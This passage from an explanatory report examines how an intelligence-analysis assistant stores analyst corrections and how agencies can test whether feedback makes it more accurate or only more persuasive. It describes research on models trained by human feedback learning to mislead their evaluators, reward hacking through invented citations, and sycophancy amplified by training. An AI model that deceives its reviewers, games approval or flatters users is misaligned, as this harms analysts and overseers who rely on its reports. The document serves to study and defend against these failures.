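To test this, the team trained CAAPT on Auriga, one of APT1's programs, and tried it on variants of Auriga. They then moved through three related programs, Bangat, Seasalt and Kurton, and their variants, roughly following the history of the group's tools. Tecuci and colleagues report that CAAPT could detect variants of a program after training on that program, and needed only limited extra training to detect other members of the family.

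This experiment has an important advantage over the one with Shamland because the researchers simulated the infections on isolated machines, so they knew what the system was supposed to find. But the paper doesn't report how many infections the system detected or missed, or how often it raised false alarms. A system that called every alert a break-in would also detect every variant. Readers would need results for harmless alerts to rule this out, and Meckl and colleagues mention that they accidentally triggered both kinds of harmless alert during their own research. The training expert also judged whether CAAPT's analysis was rapid, rigorous and transparent.

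The four programs were also fairly similar. Meckl (2015) describes them as a cluster within APT1's tools, where programs in a cluster share ways of communicating, surviving a restart or storing data. Transfer from Auriga to Kurton is therefore modest generalization, and it gives little reason to expect the rules to work on another group's methods.

### How language-model systems store corrections

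Preference training changes the model itself. Analysts compare two drafts and choose the better one, and developers use many such comparisons to train a second model that gives each draft a score. The scores predict people's choices by this formula:

chance that people prefer draft A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two drafts with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a draft that scores 2 points higher than another has about an 88 percent chance of being preferred. Developers then adjust the assistant to write higher-scoring drafts, usually while limiting how far it departs from its earlier behavior. Some methods skip the scoring model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

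Either way, the lesson ends up in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Suppose an analyst prefers the draft that puts less emphasis on the flatcars. Training on her choice might make the assistant more careful about that siding, about trains in general, or about some other feature that differed between the two drafts. The comparison records which draft she chose but not the fact behind her choice. MASH's analyst supplied that kind of fact by pointing at the ontology.

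A simpler method is to store the correction as text instead of changing the model's weights. A note might read, "Empty flatcars on the siding by the Second Armored Brigade's depot are normal in summer." People can write such notes as guidelines for the whole office. The system can also write its own notes from an analyst's feedback, which developers usually call memories. When a new question comes in, the system adds the relevant notes to the model's instructions.

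These notes are easy for a reviewer to read, but she can't assume that the model followed them. A rule-based assistant must apply a rule whose conditions are met, whereas a language model may overlook a note or give it too much weight. If the office has thousands of notes, the search that selects them may also miss the right one. And a note can influence a draft without appearing in the draft's stated reasons, as the planted hints did in the experiments described earlier. The system should therefore record which notes it gave the model for each draft.

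Learning from edits requires the least extra work from analysts, since they edit drafts anyway. Developers can treat the edited draft as preferred to the original, train the model to produce the edited text, or have a language model compare the two versions and write a note about the difference. All three methods require someone or something to work out why the analyst made the change, but the reason is often as unclear from an edit as from a log entry that says only "photograph rejected". A note based on the edit could therefore record the wrong reason.

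### Who supplies the missing reason?

*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that decides which doubtful images and their text need human review for low quality. Reviewers record a decision, a language model writes a reason for it, and developers use these reasons to train a smaller model. The language model cannot change the reviewer's decision, and its reason has to agree with that decision, so it may invent a justification for a decision that the reviewer made on other grounds or by mistake.

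Gao and colleagues therefore have a second checking step that marks each reason to keep, repair or drop. It looks for faults including confabulation and "forced rationalization". This is a sensible precaution when nobody has recorded the real reason. An intelligence agency with far fewer decisions could get better information by asking the analyst, the only person who knows why she made the change.

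The Pinterest system also has to handle corrections from an unrepresentative set of cases, because reviewers see every item the model sends them but only a sample of those it lets through. An intelligence office would have the same problem if reviewers read only the drafts that the assistant marked as doubtful.

Suppose the assistant produces 200 drafts and marks 100 as doubtful. Reviewers read all the doubtful drafts and find 30 bad ones. They check a random 10 of the other 100 and find 1 bad one. The log now contains 31 bad drafts, of which the assistant let through only 1, or 3 percent. But each of the 10 checked drafts represents ten that passed, so a better estimate is that the assistant let through 10 bad drafts out of 40, or 25 percent. With a single error in the sample, that estimate is very rough, but it is probably much closer to the truth than 3 percent. Training on the log without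 allowing for this uneven sampling would teach the assistant mostly about the kinds of error it already marks as doubtful.

Gao and colleagues record the model version and each item's score, route and chance of being checked. Using six months of stored data, they retrained the model each month and tested it on the next month's data. Their method mixed representative past cases with uncertain and recent ones. When the model let half of the items through, it missed an average of 13.29 percent of the bad ones, compared with 17.73 percent after training on a representative random selection. They separate these results from the benefits of the live system, which came from deploying the model. The signal they studied had consistent expert labels, whereas a forecast about Varenia has no comparable label on the day a reviewer reads it.

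### Reading, limiting, tracing and undoing

The methods differ in how much control they leave to a reviewer who suspects that a stored correction is wrong.

| Form of the correction | Can she read it? | Can she limit its scope? | Can she trace it to a person? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis rule | Yes, with its conditions | Yes, by changing a condition or adding an exception | Yes, if the system records the teacher | Yes, after checking related rules |
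| Written guideline or memory | Yes | In words, which the model may misapply | Yes, if it names its author and the original correction | Yes, by deleting it |
| Preference training | She can read the comparisons, but not what the model learned from them | Only loosely | To the people who made the comparisons, but rarely from a particular sentence back to one of them | By restoring an earlier model, or retraining without the correction |
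| Training on edited drafts | She can read the edits, but not what the model learned from them | Only loosely | To the editors, with the same difficulty | In the same way as preference training |

Undoing a rule takes more care than the table shows. If a reviewer decided that the Shamland correction was a mistake and removed only the "except when" condition, the old rule would apply to Shamland again, but so would the new rule about dominance. She would also have to remove the new rule and anything the analyst had since built on either change. A deleted guideline can also continue to affect the assistant's work, because the assistant may still retrieve drafts it wrote while the guideline was in force.

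Preference training is the hardest to undo selectively. Gao and colleagues keep earlier versions of their model so they can go back if a new one performs worse, but going back also discards every good lesson the model has learned since. An agency that changes vendors would lose all the lessons from preference training, since it can't move one model's weights into another. It could keep its written guidelines, but would need to test them again because the new model might interpret them differently.

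Rules and guidelines can also come from documents. Boicu and colleagues built an assistant from a think tank's report on Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that pursued chemical and biological weapons. They suggest that a junior professional could extract expertise from a report when the experts are too busy to teach. This is practical, but the report's writers may never see the rules derived from it. The record should name both the report and the person who turned it into rules, since either could be the source of a mistake.

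For these reasons, an agency would do best to store corrections to the substance of its assessments as rules or written notes, and to use preference training for matters where mistakes are easy to see, such as layout. But writing a good rule takes time and, with Disciple, sometimes requires a knowledge engineer. If an office can't spare the time or the engineer, its analysts may stop recording corrections.

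### Rules that are too broad, and exceptions that pile up

The Aum report illustrates how a rule can become too broad. The cult succeeded in making the nerve agent sarin, and one of its members had a master's degree in chemistry. Its anthrax program failed, partly because, according to the report, the man in charge had trained as a virologist, while anthrax is caused by a bacterium. Suppose an assistant learns from the sarin case that a group has the expertise for a weapon if a member has a degree in a relevant field. If the rule counts any scientific field as relevant, the assistant will credit the anthrax program with expertise it lacked.

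An agency could reduce such errors by having the assistant apply the rule automatically only when a case meets the cautious condition. When a case meets only the broad condition, the assistant would suggest the rule and wait for the analyst. Boicu and colleagues' program similarly only suggests its newest patterns until it has learned conditions for them, because without conditions they would fit too many situations to be safe to apply automatically.

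This arrangement catches rules that are too broad, but it gives the analyst more work and doesn't help with rules that are too narrow. If the assistant never offers a useful argument, the analyst may not notice it is missing.

Exceptions solve one case at a time, and they accumulate. The rule that treats cancelled leave as a sign of preparation for a move could gradually acquire exceptions for exercises, national holidays, epidemics in the barracks, and visits by the defense minister. Each exception is reasonable by itself, but the four create 16 combinations that a reviewer might have to consider, and six would create 64.

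An exception can also leave some cases covered by neither the old rule nor the new one. Suppose a third country seeks dominance over its neighbor and may be making nerve agents. The exception from Shamland could block the old rule about enemies, while the new rule's cautious condition covers only enriched uranium. If the assistant applied only cautious conditions automatically, neither rule would produce an argument about the country's motives.

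A growing list of exceptions often means that the ontology is missing a concept. The four exceptions for cancelled leave might all depend on whether the army has announced another reason for keeping its soldiers in barracks. One condition about announced reasons would be easier to check than four exceptions, and would also cover reasons that haven't come up yet. But adding a concept can affect other rules. Disciple keeps generalized versions of the examples and explanations behind each rule, and uses them to rebuild its rules automatically when the ontology changes. This saves a lot of work, but a rule approved in March may have different conditions in May even though nobody edited it. The assistant should show analysts every rule that changed, and rerun the cases that the old versions handled correctly.

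### When two analysts teach opposite rules

Suppose one analyst teaches the assistant that cancelled leave signals preparation for a move, and a colleague who has also watched Varenia for years teaches the assistant that it signals an exercise. In a system like MASH, each could correct the other's rule by adding exceptions, and the assistant's answer would depend on who had used it last. The Shamland test could not reveal this problem because it had only one teacher.

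In *Learning and Reusing Analytic Expertise*, Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016) propose that an expert analyst first teach the system, which then keeps learning from the typical analysts who use it. Those analysts will probably disagree with the expert at times. Tecuci and colleagues expect faster and better analyses because the system reuses fragments of argument that came from experts and have passed a check. But a correction from a less experienced user may not have passed any check, so it should not change the expert's rule for the whole office until a second person approves it. Until then, the user could apply it to her own assessment.

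The two analysts should also look for a fact that separates their cases. One may be thinking of leave that the army cancels at short notice, and the other of dates it announces months ahead. The assistant could then keep both rules, each with its own condition. If the analysts can't find such a fact, their disagreement is real, and the assistant should show a reviewer both arguments with their authors' names.

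Preference training tends to hide such disputes. If analysts split evenly between a draft that describes the cancelled leave as preparation and one that describes it as an exercise, the formula above gives the two drafts equal scores. A split of 60 to 40 puts the more popular draft only 0.4 points ahead. The scores are the same whether every analyst was unsure or two groups were certain of opposite things. Written guidelines keep both opinions visible, but a model given two contradictory notes may switch between them.

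### Rules that outlive their situation

A correction can be right when the analyst makes it and wrong a year later. If Bogustan signs a lasting peace with Halifaza, somebody has to remove the fact that they are enemies, but the rule about enemies can stay. The exception for the Varenian flatcars is more dangerous. If the railway moves its summer storage elsewhere, forty flatcars beside the depot become a real warning, but the assistant will still disregard them because of the old exception. This mistake can go unnoticed until the brigade moves, whereas an outdated rule that raises false alarms will soon annoy somebody enough to fix it.

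MASH is designed to detect new evidence and redo its analysis, but that would not help here, because it would apply the old exception to the new photograph and again classify it as unimportant.

Some rules last longer than others. Meckl found that APT1 changed the static features of its malware, which ordinary detection tools look for, faster than defenders could adapt, while its patterns of behavior changed more slowly. The same probably applies to armies. A railway manager's decision can make a rule about one siding obsolete in an afternoon, but a rule that heavy tanks need rail transport over long distances may hold for decades.

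Retraining a language model on recent cases, as Gao and colleagues do every month in their test, can help it keep up. This works less well for rare events, because a year may pass without a case that corrects an outdated lesson about Varenian tanks. The model's weights also carry no dates, so a reviewer can't search them for old lessons.

The analyst can do this with a rule or a written note. Each should include the date its author last confirmed it and the fact that would make it obsolete. For the flatcars, the entry could record that the exception depends on the railway's summer storage, and that an analyst must check this every May. If nobody does, the assistant should automatically stop applying the exception and show it to the analyst as an unconfirmed suggestion.

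## Does analyst feedback make the system more accurate or only more convincing?

An analyst's correction records what she believes when she makes it. If she lowers the likelihood of the Varenian move from 70 to 55 percent, the assistant learns her opinion but gets no new evidence about the brigade. Training on such corrections makes the assistant more accurate only if analysts are usually right and notice most of its errors.

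### What a correction measures

Corrections differ in how easily anyone can confirm them:

| Analyst's correction | What would confirm it | When |
|---|---|---|
| "All leave" should be "officers' leave" | The source's report | The same day |
| The argument never asks whether the railway bridge can carry the tanks | Rereading the argument | The same day |
| The flatcars are weak evidence of a move | Photographs of the siding in other summers | Within days, and only partly |
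| The likelihood is 55 percent, not 70 | The outcomes of many similar forecasts | After years, if ever |

An assistant that learns from the correction about leave almost certainly learns something true, because anyone who doubts the correction can check the report. No similar source supports the 55 percent figure.

Agencies have tried for decades to find out how often their judgments were right, and *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes several of these attempts. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. It classed 25 as proved correct, 3 as incorrect and 8 as "not yet proved incorrect". It also admitted that it had worded some judgments loosely enough to leave a wide margin of error. Abbot Smith, a CIA analyst, tried to calculate a success rate for American estimates and concluded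 in 1969 that this was impossible.

A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If Varenia calls off the move because other governments learned of it and protested, the forecast will look wrong. A more recent Canadian study was more successful, and found that analysts missed events 5 percent of the time and raised false alarms 7 percent of the time, but only 80 percent of the forecasts were clear enough to score.

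The official grades don't fill this gap. According to Riehle, ODNI's evaluators normally score finished products on eight of the nine tradecraft standards and leave out accuracy because it is so hard to determine. An agency that wants to train an assistant this year will therefore have many approvals to train it on but few known outcomes.

### Two ways to reach 96 approvals

Suppose an assistant writes 100 assessments, of which 80 are right. Analysts approve all the right ones. They notice 8 of the 20 errors, so they approve 92 assessments in total. The developers train the assistant on this feedback, and analysts approve 96 of the next 100. At least two explanations fit:

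| | Right | Wrong | Share of errors noticed | Approved | Wrong but approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 40% | 92 | 12 |
| After, if more accurate | 90 | 10 | 40% | 96 | 6 |
| After, if more convincing | 80 | 20 | 20% | 96 | 16 |

The approval count follows from a simple formula:

approved = 100 − (number of errors × share of errors noticed)

Analysts approve 96 of 100 answers whenever they notice exactly four errors. The assistant could have become much worse, with only 60 right answers, and still receive 96 approvals if analysts noticed only a tenth of its 40 errors. The approval rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so an agency needs to test separately how accurate the assistant is and how often analysts notice its errors.

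The formula also implies that the less carefully analysts check, the more training on approval rewards persuasion relative to accuracy. Before training, one more right answer per hundred would raise approvals by 0.4 per hundred. Making errors slightly harder to spot, so that analysts notice 39 percent of them instead of 40, would raise approvals by 0.2, half as much. But if analysts notice only 10 percent of the errors, one more right answer adds 0.1 approvals, while a one-point drop in detection still adds 0.2.

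Learning to write a smoother paragraph about Varenia is probably also easier than learning to predict what its army will do.

### An experiment on training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of the preference training described earlier. The experiment tested whether people could judge a model's answers as well after this training as before it.

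In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. A reader with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote short computer programs. People had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The researchers hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task, and paid them more for correct verdicts. They used 250 questions for each task.

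For the reading task, the researchers tried two sources of training scores. The general scores came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The specific scores came from people who had judged arguments about such passages without a time limit. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. The students checked programs in a similar way.

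Training barely improved correctness in any of the three versions, but approval rose in all of them.

| Version | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people approved | Verdicts that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general scores | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, specific scores | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

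With the specific scores, readers did worse than chance. Their effort had not dropped, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and readers found its invented evidence more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test the student wrote. An intelligence assistant might similarly learn to make errors that its reviewers' usual checks miss. If reviewers always confirm that a calendar exists but seldom check its year, training would do little to discourage the assistant from using last year's calendar.

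Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from what the training rewarded.

### Bugs in the experiment

These results need a serious qualification because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* One bug cut off part of the model's input for about 35 percent of the programming prompts. They argue that the bugs in the reading task left the model unable to learn to answer correctly, so it naturally learned to be persuasive.

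Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general scores. Replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and making the setup slightly more realistic removed the misleading behavior, but the model still learned little useful. When they also fixed the main bugs, training on human preferences appeared to make the model much more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions, so the other two results are in doubt rather than overturned. They don't dispute the general claim that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But nobody should use the percentages in the table to estimate how often preference training misleads people. The original models were also small, at about seven billion parameters, and are now several generations old.

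The condition that they say caused the failure can arise in intelligence work without any bug. For example, the documents on Varenia may not contain enough information to show whether the brigade will move. Training can't teach the assistant to find the answer in those documents, but it can still teach it which answers analysts like. The risk that feedback will make the assistant more convincing without making it more accurate is therefore greatest when there is little evidence.

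Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading answers from the numbers inside their model. The detector they used had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on theirs. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats such a result as a failure of the detector to transfer to a new task, which leaves open whether the model contains a signal that a better detector could find.

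That paper uses invented citations as an example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a stand-in for its real goal while doing worse on the goal itself. An answer with invented sources gets the same approval as one with real sources until somebody checks them, and the paper notes that preference training usually skips this expensive check. If analysts compare two drafts without opening the sources, a draft with five invented endnotes can easily beat one with two real ones. An agency that collects such comparisons should first have somebody check the citations.

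### Learning to agree

A system can also win approval by telling people what they already believe, which researchers call sycophancy. The analyst who typed "I'm fairly sure Varenia will march" in the earlier example met it in a single conversation, but training can build the same tendency into every draft.

Suppose analysts compare two equally well-supported drafts, one predicting that the brigade will move and the other that it will stay. Seven out of ten analysts expect a move and prefer the draft that says so. Under the scoring formula given earlier, that draft's score is 0.85 higher. In the standard method, the ideal result of training is:

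new odds = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

Here β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. Suppose the model originally predicted a move in half its drafts. It will now predict one in 70 percent of them if β is 1, 84 percent if β is 0.5, and 97 percent if β is 0.25. A preference held by seven analysts in ten can therefore lead the model to predict a move in almost every draft, even though the evidence hasn't changed and nobody asked the model to flatter them.

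*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies when preference data biases the scores toward agreement and when that bias then changes a model's behavior. It warns that uncritical agreement can support incorrect decisions and reinforce users' misconceptions. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) examines systems that carry out tasks over several steps. Many safety measures assume that human input improves a model's behavior. The paper argues that if each round of input also pushes the model toward agreement, oversight could worsen the problem it is supposed to solve.

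The paper's test material is 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated. People can barely tell the fake reviews from the real ones, so a person's objection is weak evidence that the model made a mistake. Analysts' objections to forecasts about Varenia may be similarly weak evidence. An assistant that changes its likelihood whenever an analyst objects will seem cooperative, but it will become more accurate only if the objections contain information.

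### What feedback can teach

Feedback can supply knowledge that no dataset contains. If nobody wrote down that the Varenian railway stores flatcars beside the depot in summer, a language model can't learn it from documents, but an analyst who has watched the siding for years can tell it in one sentence. This kind of knowledge is more useful in intelligence than in a field with millions of past cases, because intelligence questions often have few close precedents.

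As with override records, a correction that includes a reason is much more useful than a bare approval or rejection. Two older studies support this. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) cites a study in which a program became more accurate after users looked at the features it had relied on and removed those they considered unimportant. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes a text classifier that showed people which words it relied on and let them change the words' importance. People corrected its mistakes better than they did with a version that had neither feature. The same paper cites studies in which user feedback made a system worse.

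More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. The corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues appears to show that ordinary preference training can raise accuracy substantially. MASH correctly applied most of the rules from its first lesson to a second case, although its teacher also judged the results.

In most of these studies, someone could check the answer. They are good evidence for collecting corrections about misread sources and missing steps, but weaker evidence for collecting feedback on forecasts, which helps only if the analysts have knowledge the assistant lacks. If analysts are right on about 80 percent of forecasting questions and the assistant on about 70 percent, training the assistant to copy them would improve its accuracy. If the figures were reversed, the same training would make the assistant less accurate while raising its approval rate.

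### How giving feedback changes trust

Correcting a system can also change how much a person trusts it, even if the system never uses the corrections. In the 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, 153 online workers reviewed 90 photographs in which a program had supposedly marked human faces, with mistakes in 18 of them. Some participants only said whether the program was right. Others also corrected its mistakes by adding or deleting boxes around faces. The researchers told this second group that the program would learn from the corrections, but they had prepared all the results in advance.

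People who made corrections thought the program was less accurate and trusted it less, even when its accuracy rose from 70 percent in the first round to 90 percent in the last. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake makes it more memorable.

Smith-Renner and colleagues found the opposite in one of their two experiments, each with 180 participants. People reviewed a program that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. When the program was about 75 percent accurate, being able to give feedback made people less frustrated and more trusting. When it was about 95 percent accurate, asking them to list important words without showing them an explanation reduced their trust. The researchers never used the feedback during the experiment, so the program was no better for the people who trusted it more. Participants generally expected it to improve even if they had given no feedback.

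A later paper, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), tried to explain the conflicting results by comparing the face task with one that involved more opinion. In the second task, a program sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks and listed the five words that had most influenced each choice. Some participants could replace these words with ones they considered more relevant.

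The program was right 80 percent of the time in every round of all three experiments, but participants in the face experiment thought it got worse. In the two textbook experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, participants thought it got better, including those who gave no feedback. The researchers suggest that people adjusted their ideas to fit the program's reasoning. They acknowledge that the tasks differed in other ways, such as how much the program explained.

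The paper supports the original finding less strongly than its abstract implies. The abstract reports that giving feedback on the faces lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in the experiment, which had 107 participants and reused some of the 2020 data. However, people who corrected the boxes believed more strongly that the program had deteriorated.

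None of these participants were analysts, and most sessions lasted less than half an hour. If the pattern holds in an intelligence office, analysts who spend the day fixing misread sources might underrate an assistant that is learning from them. Those who spend it debating how much the flatcars matter might think the assistant is improving when they are only getting used to its way of arguing. A survey of analysts' trust would therefore mislead managers about whether feedback is improving the assistant.

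### Persuasion as part of the job

Intelligence writing is supposed to persuade. Riehle lists three purposes of analysis: making sense of confusing information, giving warning and persuading the reader to act. He quotes a senior US intelligence officer who calls the last of these "ethical persuasion", which must still follow the tradecraft standards. Boicu and colleagues give "defensible and persuasive conclusions" as the aim of Co-Arg, their argument-building assistant.

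Making a draft persuasive is a reasonable aim, because an accurate warning about Varenia is useless if the policymaker stops reading after the first paragraph. Putting the main message first and explaining the evidence clearly makes a draft more persuasive and easier to check. Analyst approval rewards the system for these changes, but also for leaving out the notice about the depot's open day, which makes the draft more persuasive by hiding a reason for doubt.

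Policymakers' reactions are an even worse training signal than analysts' approvals. In October 1990 the US National Intelligence Council estimated that Yugoslavia would break up within a year and correctly expected violence to follow. The estimate had little influence on policy. According to a later study that Riehle describes, officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, and two of the most senior considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and did not want to accept the conclusion. An assistant trained on these officials' reactions would have learned to avoid making this forecast, even though it was one of the better ones of the period.

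Feedback from policymakers is also scarce and unrepresentative. Few readers return the forms that agencies attach to their products, and those who do tend to be either very satisfied or very dissatisfied. In general, officials comment most often when they are unhappy. An assistant trained on these comments would learn mainly what officials dislike.

### Orthodoxy and political pressure

A team's corrections reflect its blind spots as well as its expertise. All three assessments that the British committee judged incorrect in 1951 involved China, and the reviewers blamed poor intelligence and their own failure to understand China's leaders. That committee's corrections could have taught an assistant much about the Soviet Union, but would probably have reinforced mistakes about China.

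Training an assistant to agree with a team also makes it less useful as a second opinion. Suppose the team and the assistant are each right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 32 percent of the questions, so the team will know which answers to recheck. When they agree, they will be right 94 percent of the time. If the assistant learns to always give the team's answer, they will never disagree, and their shared answer will be right only 80 percent of the time.

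An agency can reduce this risk by getting some of its feedback from outside the team. Similarly, when the Defense Intelligence Agency grades finished products, it chooses evaluators from a different division than the author's. Outside evaluators may know less about Varenia, but they are less likely to share the team's assumptions.

Analysts may also change a judgment because they fear how their superiors will react. In *What They Want to Hear*, an article on the politicization of US intelligence, Curlee (2026) alleges that people in the agencies are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that "silence is the only job security". Her allegation is about pressure on people, and no public evidence shows that an agency's assistant has absorbed a political preference, so what follows is conjecture.

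Suppose the government insists that Varenia is peaceful. Analysts receive 40 drafts that call various hostile moves "likely", and they soften 30 of them to avoid trouble. The developers treat these edits as corrections and train the assistant on them. The next 40 drafts already use the softer wording, and analysts change only 3. The editing rate has fallen from 75 percent to 7.5 percent, which a manager could easily mistake for greater accuracy.

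The training would also hide the pressure. There would be no record of who weakened each judgment and when, because the machine would produce the weaker judgment itself. Analysts who are told to soften a draft can complain to the ombuds, but they may not realize there is anything to complain about if the draft is already soft when they receive it.

Keeping the original drafts could instead expose political pressure. Thirty edits in the same direction, with no new evidence to justify them, would be hard to explain as ordinary corrections. But someone would have to examine the log, and that person would need protection from the superiors the analysts were afraid to displease.

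## How can an agency test whether the system deserves more trust?

To find out whether feedback has made an assistant more accurate or only more persuasive, an agency needs a copy of the assistant saved before the feedback, questions that are new to both versions, and judges with no stake in the result.

### Comparing the assistant before and after feedback

The agency saves one copy of the assistant before analysts start correcting it and another six months later. Both copies answer the same 200 questions from the same documents, with the same instructions. If the vendor has replaced the underlying model in the meantime, the agency should also test the new model without the analysts' feedback. Otherwise it would mistake the vendor's improvement for an effect of the feedback.

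The analysts who gave the feedback should not choose the questions, because they would tend to pick the kinds of cases their feedback covered. The test must also keep the answers from both copies. A language model whose training data includes news of the Varenian brigade's move can repeat that news instead of forecasting the move. A single document from the following week can also reveal the answer.

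The judges are analysts who know the subject but took no part in the teaching. For each question, a judge sees a draft from only one version, picked at random, because someone who had read the first draft would have its arguments in mind when judging the second. A colleague removes the version numbers and gives all the drafts the same layout. Before opening the draft, the judge writes down her own estimate of the likelihood. She then checks the draft as she normally would and accepts or rejects it. At the end, she guesses which version wrote each draft. If the judges guess right much more than half the time, they could tell the versions apart, so their verdicts may reflect what they expected of each version.

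Meanwhile, someone who has seen neither the drafts nor the verdicts establishes what actually happened. These invented results show how the outcomes could differ:

| | Before feedback | After, more accurate | After, more persuasive | After, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions out of 200 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Share of wrong conclusions accepted | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong conclusions accepted | 12 | 6 | 24 | 18 |

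In the last column, the assistant deserves more trust than before, but the office passes on 18 errors instead of 12. The agency should probably keep the new version and change how people review its output.

Small gains can easily be luck. If the two versions agree on 170 of the 200 questions, and the new version gets 20 of the other 30 right while the old one gets 10, accuracy has risen by five percentage points. But two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

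### Scoring a forecast against what happened

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent for the Varenian move scores 0.09 if the brigade moves and 0.49 if it stays. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

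| Question | Happened? | Old version | Score | New version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 2 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 3 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 4 | No | 70% | 0.49 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 5 | No | 70% | 0.49 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | | 0.084 |

The old version did no better here than someone who answered 50 percent every time. Five questions are far too few for a real test, but the calculation works the same way with five hundred.

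The score also penalizes overconfidence. If events that the assistant gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, those forecasts score 0.21 on average. If feedback teaches it to write 90 percent for the same events, the average worsens to 0.25, although readers may well prefer the more confident draft.

Good calibration alone doesn't justify more trust, because a perfectly calibrated assistant can still be useless. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. An assistant that gives every event a 30 percent probability is calibrated, but it doesn't help the analyst see which events are more likely. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. A second assistant gives 60 percent to 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10 percent to the other 60, of which 6 happen. It is equally well calibrated but scores 0.15 because it has better discrimination, meaning it tends to give higher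 probabilities to the events that happen. An agency should report calibration and discrimination separately, since a simple formula can often correct poor calibration but can't add discrimination.

These tests don't work on a forecast as vague as "tensions along the border may increase". Even "the brigade will move to the border" is open to dispute if only two of its five battalions go. Before either version of the system answers, the agency has to define what counts as a move, for example at least three battalions within 20 kilometers of the border by midnight on 30 June, and choose the source that will settle it. Both versions must then give a probability that the move will happen.

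If the agency scores only the clear statements in ordinary drafts, an assistant can improve its score by being vague about hard questions. The agency should therefore publish the share of judgments it could not score.

### How accurate are analysts and language models?

The agency can compare the assistant's scores with those of human analysts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. Calibration and discrimination were very good. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and analysts did better on easier questions. Their main fault was underconfidence, as they stated more doubt than their record justified, especially on harder questions and those more important to policy. Adjusting the probabilities with a formula removed much of this underconfidence.

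These results are encouraging for the analysts, but if they habitually lower a sound 90 percent estimate to 75, an assistant trained on their corrections will learn to be underconfident too. The results come only from Canadian strategic reports, and an agency whose analysts have a worse record shouldn't assume they apply to its own analysts.

To compare the system's forecasts with its analysts' forecasts, an agency has to give both the same questions. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches the news before it forecasts. Its average Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on forecasting sites. Models have improved greatly since, so the gap may have closed. An agency can't compare the 0.179 with its own analysts' average on other questions, because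 easy questions produce lower scores.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a model to consult. Some had an assistant with instructions to forecast well, others had one with instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often such events usually happen, and a control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both assistants improved accuracy by 24 to 28 percent over the control group. When the researchers excluded one unusual question, the improvement was 41 percent with the assistant instructed to forecast well and 29 percent with the overconfident one.

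The bad assistant's success shows why the agency needs to compare the old and new versions directly. People might do better with either version than with no assistant, whether or not the feedback had helped.

### Do analysts still catch planted mistakes?

Outcomes take months to arrive, but an agency can measure within a week whether analysts still notice errors. It puts known mistakes into some of the drafts, called seeded errors, and counts how many the analysts find. In the Varenia draft, a tester could do this in several ways:

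| Seeded error | Change to the draft | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted false source | Cites an invented report that a second officer confirmed the cancelled leave | Looking for the report |
| Removed evidence | Omits the notice of the open day at the depot | Searching the files without relying on the draft |
| Reversed link | Counts the open day as evidence for a move | Asking what the evidence implies |

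The agency should report the results separately for each type of error. Analysts who find every false source but never notice missing evidence would have a respectable average that hides a serious weakness.

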